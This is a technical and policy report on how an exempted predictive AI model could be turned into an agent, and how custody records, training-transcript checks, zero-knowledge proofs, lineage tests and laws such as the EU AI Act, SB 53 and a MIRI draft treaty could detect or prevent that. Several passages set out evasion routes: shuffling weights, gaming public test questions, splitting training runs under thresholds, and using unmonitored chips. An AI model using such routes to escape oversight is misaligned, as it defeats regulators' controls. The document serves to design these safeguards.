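2. **Transfer.** When the laboratory sends the hospital a copy, both sign an entry that gives the hash and names the machines that will hold the files.
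3. **Modification.** The hospital gets permission to update the model on its own patient records. Afterwards it signs an entry with the hashes of the old weights, the training data, the training code and the new weights.
4. **Renewed check.** An inspector examines the new weights and signs the result. Until then the new hash has no certificate, since the safety argument for the original covered only the process that produced it.
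5. **Service.** Whoever runs the model can prove that a given answer came from weights in the record.

Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry visibly breaks the links that follow. A person can sign the entries, or a chip with a built-in key can do it automatically.

Existing tools cover only parts of this. Sharif points out that Sigstore, the signing system behind the tool described above, covers neither training data nor a model's answers. CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats for listing software components, can describe a model's ancestry but provide no cryptographic way to verify the description. Sharif proposes a single framework that would link training data to each answer through an unbroken series of signatures. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the body that writes the internet's technical standards, and has no official standing.

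Even a perfect record has a large gap, because an employee could copy the predictor and retrain it at home without adding an entry. Every existing entry would still be true, so a clean record shows only that the registered copies are in order. Whether other copies exist depends on the security around the files. Records would be more useful if every powerful model in a data centre had to have one, because an inspector could then act on a missing record without having to prove where the model came from.

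### Checking the training behind an entry

A signed entry can also be false, because the signature proves only that the hospital made the declaration. The hospital could declare that it trained the model on patient records and omit that it also trained it on recordings of people operating computers.

Most of the ideas for checking such declarations come from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023). In this scheme, the trainer gives the inspector a transcript consisting of the data in order, the training code and the weights saved at regular intervals. The inspector then looks for signs that the transcript is fake.

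One test relies on memorisation, because a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For a passage d and saved weights W, Choi and colleagues calculate

M(d, W) = average error on held-out text − error on d

In an honest transcript, M jumps at the first save after the model trained on d, then slowly declines. If the trainer invented the saved weights, the jump is missing. Choi and colleagues sampled 1 per cent of the data and estimate that their new tests add 1.3 per cent to the original run's computation. For the 70-billion-weight predictor in the earlier arithmetic, this would be about 57,000 GPU-hours, more than the 39,000 GPU-hours that the corrected estimate allowed for converting it with RL.

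The inspector can also rerun part of the training. It starts from one set of saved weights, repeats the declared steps, and measures how far the result is from the next saved set. The two never match exactly because rounding differs between runs, so the inspector has to allow some distance.

Finally, the trainer must use a hash of the whole dataset to generate the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single record then scrambles the order, so it is impractical to invent a false dataset afterwards that would produce the same finished model.

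Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, saved it 18 times, and then attacked their own transcripts. The memorisation test exposed a transcript that joined two different runs and another with invented saves in the middle. The test could not detect undeclared text, because the inspector doesn't have that text to test. Rerunning the affected segment did reveal it, even when it made up only 5 per cent of the segment and came from a different source. But they concede that their defences would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

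Conversion could require very little data; the earlier arithmetic assumed 100 million tokens of supervised fine-tuning. If a laboratory saved its weights 1,000 times during a run of 15 trillion tokens, each segment would contain 15 billion tokens, and the hidden recordings would make up 0.7 per cent of one segment. An inspector could make the recordings harder to hide by requiring more frequent saves near the end of the run, when added data probably affects the finished model most. With a save every billion tokens over the last 15 billion, the recordings would make up 10 per cent of a segment. Rerunning those 15 billion tokens would take about 4,400 GPU-hours, or a thousandth of the original training.

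Permitted modifications are much easier to verify than the original run. Fine-tuning the same predictor on 100 million tokens takes 29 GPU-hours, so an inspector could start from the registered weights and repeat the entire fine-tuning run for about $60. The scheme doesn't apply to RL, because nobody knows in advance what data the model will generate. This limitation matters little for an exempted predictor, whose permitted updates should not include RL anyway. However, a rerun would not reveal whether the hospital had used a reward to select the records.

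### Testing private weights

All of these checks require the trainer to show the inspector its weights and data. The trainer can avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it.

Proving a whole training run in this way is still far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, an old image-recognition network. At that rate, proving R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would take about 108 days, and R1-Zero is a much larger model. Researchers are also working on proofs for fine-tuning alone. *VRMaaS* (2026) cites one such system, VeriLoRA (2026).

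Liang and colleagues prove a test result instead. The auditor decides what to measure, such as the error in predicting the next token. The trainer then commits to its weights by publishing a short string that fixes them, much as a hash would. The auditor reveals the test passages only after this commitment, so the trainer can't adjust the model to do well on them. The trainer runs the model and proves that the committed weights produced the reported score. Creating the proof for a language model's main operations took 41 to 59 seconds with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second.

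This would suit the renewed check after a permitted modification, because the hospital could not have one model tested and then register another. The auditor could ask for the old and new weights' scores on recordings of people operating computers. If the new weights predict the recorded commands much better, the hospital probably trained them on something similar. If they do not, that is weaker evidence that the model has not become an agent, because an agent trained with RL might operate a computer well without getting better at predicting what people type, and the proof covers only the passages that the auditor chose.

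### Checking a served answer

A company could register one set of weights and use another to answer its customers. Sending the same query to the registered weights and comparing the answers may not show which weights the company used, because a model can give different answers to the same input. *LLM-42* (2026) attributes this to rounding, which makes the sum of many numbers depend slightly on the order in which the chip adds them. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeated runs of the same model on the same input differed from the original.

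*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by fixing the random seed that the provider uses to pick each token. An honest provider then has very little freedom over which tokens to output, and a checker with a trusted copy of the weights can tell whether the copy would have produced each one. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the proper model from one compressed to 4 bits per weight. It adds no work for the provider, but the checker has to run the trusted copy.

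A converted model should usually differ from the original more than a compressed one does. But someone could train an adapter that changes the model's behaviour only on certain requests, and the model would still produce the expected tokens on all the others. To catch this, the checker would have to sample the affected requests, which is easiest if the provider keeps a log of real queries and can't choose which of them to hand over.

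Proofs that need no trusted copy take much longer to produce. *Seal, Then Sample* describes a prototype that works with Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. Registering the model took 5.4 hours and a single inference took 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent running the model in exact integer arithmetic. The checker then needed 46 seconds and no access to the weights. To save time, the prototype splits the calculation into 163 chunks and proves only five. If the chunks are chosen at random, a provider that tampered with half of them would have a 97 per cent chance of being caught, but one that tampered with a single chunk would have only a 3 per cent chance. At 13.9 hours per answer, the method could be used for occasional audits but not routinely.

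A finished Scientist AI might be easier to check than a chatbot, because an inspector could recompute the probability it gave and allow a small margin for rounding. For both systems, the check covers only submitted answers, and a thief who runs a converted copy on a private cluster has no reason to submit any.

### Lineage tests on weights

An inspector who finds an unregistered model can run a lineage test, a statistical test of whether one model derives from another. The most reliable versions compare the two models' weights.

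*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether two models share an origin. The units inside a layer of a neural network have no natural order. If two laboratories independently train models that each contain a unit responding to dates, it may be unit 812 in one and unit 3,070 in the other, depending on the random starting weights. Fine-tuning changes the units slightly but leaves them in the same positions. The test therefore pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If units throughout the layer usually pair with the unit of the same number, the models almost certainly share an origin. The test produces a p-value, the probability of finding at least this much agreement between models that started independently.

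Zhu and colleagues tried this test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a computer to store as ordinary numbers. One of the models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens. That is 75 times the 10 billion tokens of RL in the earlier conversion example, so a converted predictor should be easy to recognise. The test also confirmed that Miqu derives from Llama 2, as Mistral's chief executive had said.

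Someone who knows about the test can defeat this simple version by shuffling the units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version to handle this. In the models they studied, two tables of weights feed the same units, so any shuffle has to reorder both tables in the same way. The second version matches the two models' units using one table, then again using the other, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It still separated all the related pairs of models from the unrelated ones, even when the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It also identified which layers Meta had kept when it pruned Llama 3.1-8B to make a smaller model. Unlike the simple version, it has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms.

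Some older methods of tracing a model's ancestry fail after pruning, which removes part of a model to make it smaller. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that one common measure of similarity between weights falls almost to zero after pruning. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds that existing methods also tend to mistake training on similar text for shared ancestry. Its own test looks for traces of the random starting weights, and it identified the descendants of a base model even when unrelated models had gone through the same further training.

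*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) tests whether two models are related using only their weights, without test data. The method multiplies the weight tables in each block of the network, removes a pattern that all trained models share, and compares what is left. On versions of GPT-2 with about 30 million weights, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, even after pruning removed up to 70 per cent of the weights. Shuffling or rescaling the units did not change the score.

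This test needs unrelated models with the same dimensions, because it classifies two models as related only if their score is higher than those of all the unrelated comparisons. With seven such comparisons, as in the paper's trial on public Llama 2 models, it can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in eight. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a hundred would require 99 comparisons. A new design such as Scientist AI would have few or no unrelated models of the same shape, so the tests by Zhu and colleagues would be a better choice.

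Neither group's test shows which model came first, and two models may also be related because both descend from a third. For a registered predictor, the registration date would often resolve this. Getting the suspect model's weights is harder, because either someone must have published them or the regulator must have the power to demand them.

### Lineage tests by query

If the suspect model is available only as a service, the inspector must judge it by its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models. They count how often the suspect picks the same next token as each of the others. If it agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control, they conclude that it derives from that parent.

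The experiments covered more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. Using 3,000 openings per model, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of its positive results were correct. With more openings, it found more derived models but also more that were merely similar. The choice of controls made a large difference. With four controls picked at random from the more varied of two collections, fewer than 10 per cent of the positive results were correct. An inspector might struggle to find good controls for a predictor unlike anything else on the market.

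*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) repeated this test under conditions closer to conversion. When the parent was a base model and many of the suspects were chatbots, the test found only 2 per cent of the relatives at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Much of the trouble arose because the inspector gave the base model plain text but gave the chatbots the same text wrapped in their usual conversation markers, which changed their answers. When every model received plain text, the test did very well again. But a company that offers a converted agent as a service may not let an inspector send plain text.

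Stemma uses multiple-choice questions to reduce this problem. From 3,000 questions, it selects 40 to which the parent confidently gives a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely give. A suspect that makes the same mistakes is probably a relative. Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma found 87.8 per cent of the relatives at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and 91.8 per cent when the parent was a base model. Checking a suspect took 38 seconds.

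| Test | Access needed | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both sets of weights | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 | The version that resists shuffling has no exact guarantee |
| Thakur and Khoury | Both sets of weights, of the same shape | Separated all 45 pairs of small GPT-2 models | Needs many unrelated models of the same shape |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Queries to the suspect, the parent and the controls | Found 80–90% of derived models; 90–95% of positive results were correct | Sensitive to prompt format and choice of controls |
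| Zhang and colleagues | The parent's token scores and queries to the suspect | Found 87.8% of relatives, with 1% false alarms | Relies on unusual mistakes in a public set of questions |

As in the screening of fine-tuning jobs, even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means that many flagged models are unrelated when few models are relatives. If 10 out of 1,000 models derive from the predictor, Stemma would flag about 9 of them and about 10 of the 990 others. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the score as the only basis for enforcement. A sensible use would be to decide which companies must hand over their weights for a more reliable test.

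Neither group tested its method against a converter who knows how it works. Stemma's questions come from a public examination, so the converter could train the agent to answer that examination differently. Heavy fine-tuning can also remove the similarity that Nikolić and colleagues look for, although they note that that much fine-tuning could cost nearly as much as training a new model.

Stemma might also work less well on a finished Scientist AI, because the method depends on confident mistakes and the Predictor is meant to make as few of them as possible. The Predictor could still supply the scores the method needs by estimating the probability of each answer.

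A developer could instead plant a mark in the weights so they can be recognized later. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a method that hides an owner's code in a model's pattern of responses, and reports that nearly all of the code survived fine-tuning on three sets of instructions. Heavier pruning damaged the code more. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 review in which no watermark reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning, so the newer result needs independent testing. The developer would have to plant the mark before certification, because planting it changes the hash. The mark is also of little use against the developer, who knows where it is.

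### Tracing a distilled student

A student model that starts from its own random weights inherits none of the teacher's. Zhu and colleagues therefore count the two models as independent, and distilled students scored near zero in Thakur and Khoury's experiments. Both results are correct under the tests' own definitions, but they mean that a converter can avoid the best lineage tests by training a new model on the predictor's answers instead of reusing its weights.

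Other researchers look for traces of the teacher in the student's behaviour. *Poster* (2026) trains some models on a teacher's worked answers and others on independent reference answers, then checks which group a suspect model resembles, for example in the probability it assigns to the teacher's exact wording. The two groups were completely separate, though the study is preliminary. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tries to limit false accusations by naming a teacher only when two different sets of prompts both give significant results for the same teacher.

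Methods for detecting distillation need different kinds of access. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) presents a method that requires the student's weights but not the teacher's. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) uses the probabilities a student assigns to its own output tokens to test whether it was trained on particular data. A developer that logs its model's answers could use a test like this to check whether a competitor had trained on them.

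These methods work only if the teacher's outputs leave a recognisable trace, and a predictor that returns only probabilities may not leave one. In the online-order example, the student's training data contain only the top-ranked action, not the predictor's probabilities. If the predictor instead supplies the reward for RL, the student trains only on its own outputs. The student might still inherit some of the predictor's unusual mistakes about which actions work. A test modelled on Stemma could check for these mistakes, but nobody appears to have tried this.

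The better evidence is probably outside the model. The predictor's query log would contain the converter's questions, and a transcript of the student's training would show where its labels or rewards came from. Both records are available only if somebody kept them, and the laboratory that owns the predictor controls the query log.

### What each check still establishes

Of these checks, only evaluating the new model directly works without knowing where the model came from. The inspector still needs to find the model and get access to it, and the evaluation measures only the behaviour that the tests bring out.

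| Check | Authorized fine-tuning | Secret fine-tuning of a copy | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-run inspection | The original run met the rule. The inspector can verify the new run separately, often by repeating all of it. | The original run met the rule. This is no evidence about the copy. | The predictor's run met the rule. This is no evidence about the student. |
| Weight hash | The new file differs from the certified one. After registration, its own hash identifies it. | The registered file is unchanged. If an inspector obtains the altered copy, the hash shows only that it isn't the certified file. | The predictor is unchanged. The student's hash has no connection with it. |
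| Custody record | Who changed the weights, which version they started from and what data they declared. | Who held registered copies and might have leaked one. The secret copy has no entry. | Who had access to the predictor and, if the holder logs queries, what they asked. |
| Lineage test | The new weights descend from the declared original. | The copy descends from the predictor. The evidence is strong with both sets of weights and weaker with queries alone. | Tests on weights find no relation. Tests on outputs may detect copied text, but nobody has shown that they can detect a predictor used as a reward. |
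| Renewed evaluation | How the new model behaves on the inspector's tests. | How the copy behaves on the tests, if the inspector can find and run it. | How the student behaves on the tests, whatever its origin. |

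## How laws and draft treaties treat modified models

An inspector who traces an agent back to an exempted predictor can do little unless some rule makes the change unlawful or holds somebody responsible for it. No law in force exempts predictors, but lawmakers have already had to decide what happens when one company trains a model and another retrains it. Most use FLOP thresholds far above what conversion takes. They set them that high because they reasonably wanted to spare people who make small changes from duties meant for those who build large models.

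The example is again the predictor with 70 billion weights, which took 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP to train and would take 5.6×10²¹ FLOP to convert into an agent with RL.

### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider is whoever develops or commissions the model and offers it on the EU market under its own name. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", and the provider must also test it, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

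A company that retrains someone else's model usually has none of these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For the example predictor, that threshold is 2.1×10²⁴ FLOP, 375 times the compute of the RL run. By the earlier estimates, even ten times the RL compute that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero would be only about 4 per cent of the base model's training compute.

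If the modifier can't know or estimate how much compute the original model took, fixed thresholds apply, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The thresholds are one-third of 10²³ FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Even the lower threshold, 3.3×10²² FLOP, is about six times the compute used in the RL run.

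A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data, unless the original model carries systemic risk. In that case, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

The one-third test doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note, explains that later training by the provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and is "never a new model". A laboratory that converted its own predictor would have to update its documentation, but the model would legally remain the same one.

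Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that a third party that significantly modifies one of these models doesn't seem to get the extra time, at least for its own modification. This is the closest European law comes to an exemption that lapses on retraining, but whether a modification is significant depends on the same one-third test of training compute.

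The Commission could be stricter with a converter. According to Slaughter and May, the test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the amount of compute is only an indication of that. Turning a predictor into an agent might well be such a change, even at 1/1,100 of the original compute. The guidelines also don't bind the courts, and the Commission says it will assess each case individually. But the Commission presents the high threshold as a deliberate choice to keep most fine-tuning free of new duties, so a converter could reasonably rely on that threshold.

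The AI Act's classification of a Scientist AI is less clear. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A Predictor that returns only a number fails the second condition. The Commission excludes a model trained only to forecast the weather, for example, even at 10²⁴ FLOP. But a Predictor that answers questions on any subject is far more general, and it might still count as general-purpose because the guidelines allow exceptions for such models. Adding an output layer that writes commands would remove most of this doubt, because the Commission counts code as text, so conversion could change the model's legal category.

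### American laws and bills

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law applies to broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) confirms that this total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a developer can't stay below the limit by splitting training into stages.

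Conversion would rarely push the total over the limit, though. The example predictor used about one-sixteenth of the compute limit, and the RL run would add less than 0.1 per cent to that. Even a predictor trained with 9.9×10²⁵ FLOP would need another 10²⁴ FLOP to cross the limit, about 180 times what the example RL run uses.

A cumulative count also makes a model's status permanent, because further training can never lower the total. That suits a duty, which should survive small changes to the model, but not an exemption for predictors, which should end after even a small change of the wrong kind, such as RL. Counting FLOP can't identify such a change, because a week of RL can add the same amount as a week of further predictive training.

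SB 53 applies the same compute threshold to predictors and agents, although the harms it aims to prevent depend on the kind of training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds of catastrophic risk, including a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention and a model evading the control of its developer or user. Both are much more likely with an agent than with a predictor.

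SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt more directly with derivative models. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, it would have required developers of especially advanced systems to assess their risks. Under its final version, a company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3×10²⁵ FLOP, would have become the developer of a new model. If the fine-tuning fell below either threshold, the result would have remained a derivative, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that it didn't pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

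SB 1047 would have made the original laboratory partly responsible for agents that other people made from the weights of a predictor large enough to fall under the bill. The laboratory would have had a strong reason to measure, before release, how easily the model could be turned into an agent. It would also have had a reason never to publish weights, even those of models that are useful to researchers and hard to misuse.

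The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. It defined distillation as supervised training of a smaller model using a larger model or its outputs. New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's, so this wording may not reflect current law, but it is still an example of how to draft such a clause.

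The clause would have missed most conversions of this kind. In the online-order example, fine-tuning a small student on a predictor's answers took less than two GPU-hours, which costs a few dollars. Someone who used the predictor to score another model's actions during RL would probably have fallen outside the definition, because RL isn't supervised training. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that under the New York bill, harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A predictor's developer could argue that harm from an agent someone else had trained did not meet that test.

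In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. An export rule can stop a lawful transfer to a foreign buyer, but it doesn't restrict a domestic laboratory that retrains the same weights.

### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has much lower limits. It is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and concedes that the political will for one doesn't yet exist. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters",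 including fine-tuning and RL. Any training after a model's first long stage counts as post-training, which has a lower limit.

| FLOP in one run | Training a new model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | Prohibited |

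To get approval for a training run, the trainer must report the code, the data and the expected FLOP in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before the run starts. The inspectors also check that the run uses only training methods from an approved list.

Scher and colleagues set the ceiling of 10²³ FLOP with existing models in mind. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download. They consider it impossible to stop people using these models but feasible to stop large modifications, so they treat any further training of a model older than the treaty as post-training. Unlike the EU's one-third threshold, this ceiling doesn't rise with the original model's training compute. For the example predictor, the EU threshold is 21 times higher.

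The draft treaty has no exemption for predictors, and training one of this size would violate its general ban. A laboratory would need a carve-out from the treaty's technical agency, which may grant them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe" by the agency's head. The United States and China could each veto a carve-out. A predictor that answers questions on every subject is broader than the specific applications listed, but the agency might allow it if it trusted LawZero's safety argument.

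Such a carve-out would cover the training run, but the ordinary post-training rules would apply to the finished predictor, and they require no approval below 10²² FLOP. The RL run uses 56 per cent of that limit. Someone could therefore lawfully turn the predictor into an agent, even though the predictor existed only because the agency had judged it safe to train. The agency may test models from declared runs, but nobody has to declare a run this small.

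A separate article restricts research, including work on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on ways to evade the compute limits. It might stop someone from publishing a much more efficient way to convert models, but probably not from applying a published RL recipe to a finished predictor, because that adds nothing to what researchers know.

Scher and colleagues don't mention distillation in their definitions. If a converter fine-tunes an existing small model on the predictor's answers, the ordinary limits on post-training apply to the small model. Two GPU-hours of fine-tuning uses less than 3×10¹⁸ FLOP, far below the monitoring limit. Running the predictor to get those answers isn't a training run, because it doesn't adjust the predictor's weights. Unlike California's law, the draft also has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same weights. A converter could perform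 ten runs of 9×10²¹ FLOP, each below the monitoring limit, for a total of 9×10²² FLOP. Copying California's cumulative count would close this gap, but it wouldn't affect a conversion that needs only one small run.

The draft is much stricter about chips than about weights. Governments must register every cluster above a certain size and update the register at least every 90 days. They must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the technical agency can demand custody records for the move. Even a broken chip counts as working until the agency certifies that it has been destroyed. The draft has no comparable presumption for weights. A similar rule could treat every derivative of a certified predictor as an agent until an inspector finds otherwise.

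### Ten days on sixteen chips

Under the draft, anyone may keep up to 16 H100s, or chips of equal capacity, outside monitored sites. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. An H100 can perform 9.9×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and real training might achieve 40 per cent of that:

16 × 9.9×10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 6.3×10¹⁵ FLOP per second

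5.6×10²¹ / 6.3×10¹⁵ ≈ 880,000 seconds, or about 10 days

After the tenfold correction for RL's slowness, the run would take about 100 days. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory. Retraining all 70 billion weights by a common method needs about 1,120 GB, not counting working space, so it would barely fit, while training an adapter would need far less memory.

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 chips because that many chips would need two years to train a model at the prohibited scale of 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is sensible for training from scratch, but it provides little protection against someone converting a trained model.

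Whether a run is lawful under the draft is separate from whether anyone would notice it. The table compares the example run with a longer RL run of 2×10²² FLOP on the same predictor. The longer run would take the 16 chips between 36 days and a year.

| RL run without approval | Lawful under the draft? | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6×10²¹ FLOP on 16 unmonitored chips | Yes | Probably not |
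| 5.6×10²¹ FLOP in a monitored data centre | Yes | Probably |
| 2×10²² FLOP on 16 unmonitored chips | No | Probably not, unless someone reports it |
| 2×10²² FLOP in a monitored data centre | No | Probably |

Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, which Scher and colleagues compare to the power use of 16 average American homes. They judge that satellites and electricity records don't help find clusters this small, that sales records help somewhat, and that informants and black-market monitoring may help more. They expect the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips to take two years. Owners of exactly 16 chips don't have to register them.

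Inspectors could also have trouble in a monitored data centre. Connecting the chips with slow cables is one way to prevent training while still allowing the use of existing models, because conventional training moves much more data between chips than running a model does. RL with an adapter moves less data than conventional training. Most of the work is generating text, and if each server holds a full copy of the model, only the small adapter's updates have to travel between servers, so slow cables might hardly slow the training. The draft also provides for rerunning declared workloads, which would be a better check if the operator declared the run honestly.

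A lower threshold would require approval for the ten-day run. But at 10²¹ FLOP, 16 chips would reach the limit in under two days, and university researchers would need permission for much of their ordinary work. The threshold would have to be even lower, below 4.2×10¹⁹ FLOP, to cover the supervised fine-tuning in the earlier arithmetic.

Banning conversion at any amount of compute would burden fewer people, because it would restrict only one kind of training and leave other small runs alone. A ban would not make a conversion easier to detect, but it might make someone more likely to report it. The draft protects people who disclose violations, and even offers them asylum, but an employee who knows about a conversion has no violation to disclose if the conversion is lawful. A ban would also give an inspector grounds to act if a lineage test later showed which model an agent came from. It would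 have the least effect on one or two people who own their chips and have no colleagues to report them.

### What an exemption could attach to

A law that exempts predictive models could apply the exemption to the training run, the finished weights, the organisation that holds them, or each later use of compute. This choice determines which ways of turning a predictor into an agent stay legal and who bears the burden of preventing the others.

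| The exemption covers | Holder retrains the weights | Someone trains another model on the outputs | Someone retrains a stolen copy | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training run | Lawful | Lawful | Only the theft is unlawful | One inspection |
| The weights | Needs new approval | Lawful, unless the rule also covers outputs | Unlawful, but hard to detect | Approval for every update |
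| The holder | Breaches the licence | Breaches the licence if the holder does it; users are bound only by their own terms | Unlawful without a licence, but hard to detect | Licensing, audits and little open publication |
| Each use of compute | Needs approval above the threshold | Needs approval above the threshold | Needs approval above the threshold; easy to evade on unmonitored chips | Approval for everyone who trains models above the threshold |

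MIRI's carve-outs exempt the training run, which is the simplest approach to administer. The inspector checks the code and data once, and a hospital that later adapts the exempted predictor needs no permission. But the exemption places no conditions on what happens to the model after training, so only other rules can prevent someone from converting it into an agent.

An exemption for one identified weights file ends as soon as anyone changes the file. The exemption would have to name every file that runs, including adapters, and even harmless changes would need approval. If 100 hospitals each updated their copy once a month, an inspector would have 1,200 updates a year to check. Rerunning them at about $60 each would cost $72,000, so most of the burden would be staff time and delay.

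A regulator could shorten the delay by approving kinds of update in advance. MIRI's draft does something similar on a small scale, with its technical agency approving a list of minor changes to the training procedure before a monitored run begins. For a predictor, a list of approved updates could include storing the weights in fewer bits and repeating the original training with new observations, provided the holder hadn't selected those observations by outcome.

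A licence could bind the laboratory that owns the predictor, which a limit on queries does not. It could forbid the laboratory from retraining the model as an agent or using the model's answers as the reward for training another model. It could also require security, query logs and access for inspectors. Large laboratories could meet these requirements more easily than a small research group, which might have to work through a licensed host. A regulator would also have to keep checking the licensee.

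A rule could also regulate each use of compute. The exemption would then let the predictor's owner run the original training and answer queries, but any further training would need separate approval. Because this rule doesn't depend on proving where a model came from, it can cover models distilled from the predictor and stolen copies of it. It is also the least targeted option. With a threshold of 10¹⁹ FLOP, one H100 would reach the limit in about seven hours, so people training models unrelated to any predictor would have to apply for approval.

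The best approach is probably to combine compute monitoring with a licence that names the exempted weights and lapses if the holder trains them, or any other model, on outcomes that the predictor forecasts. Monitoring could then focus on large training runs, where it works best and affects the fewest people. The licence would have to forbid the holder from publishing the weights, because people who downloaded them would not have agreed to its conditions. It should also require the holder to give independent researchers access.
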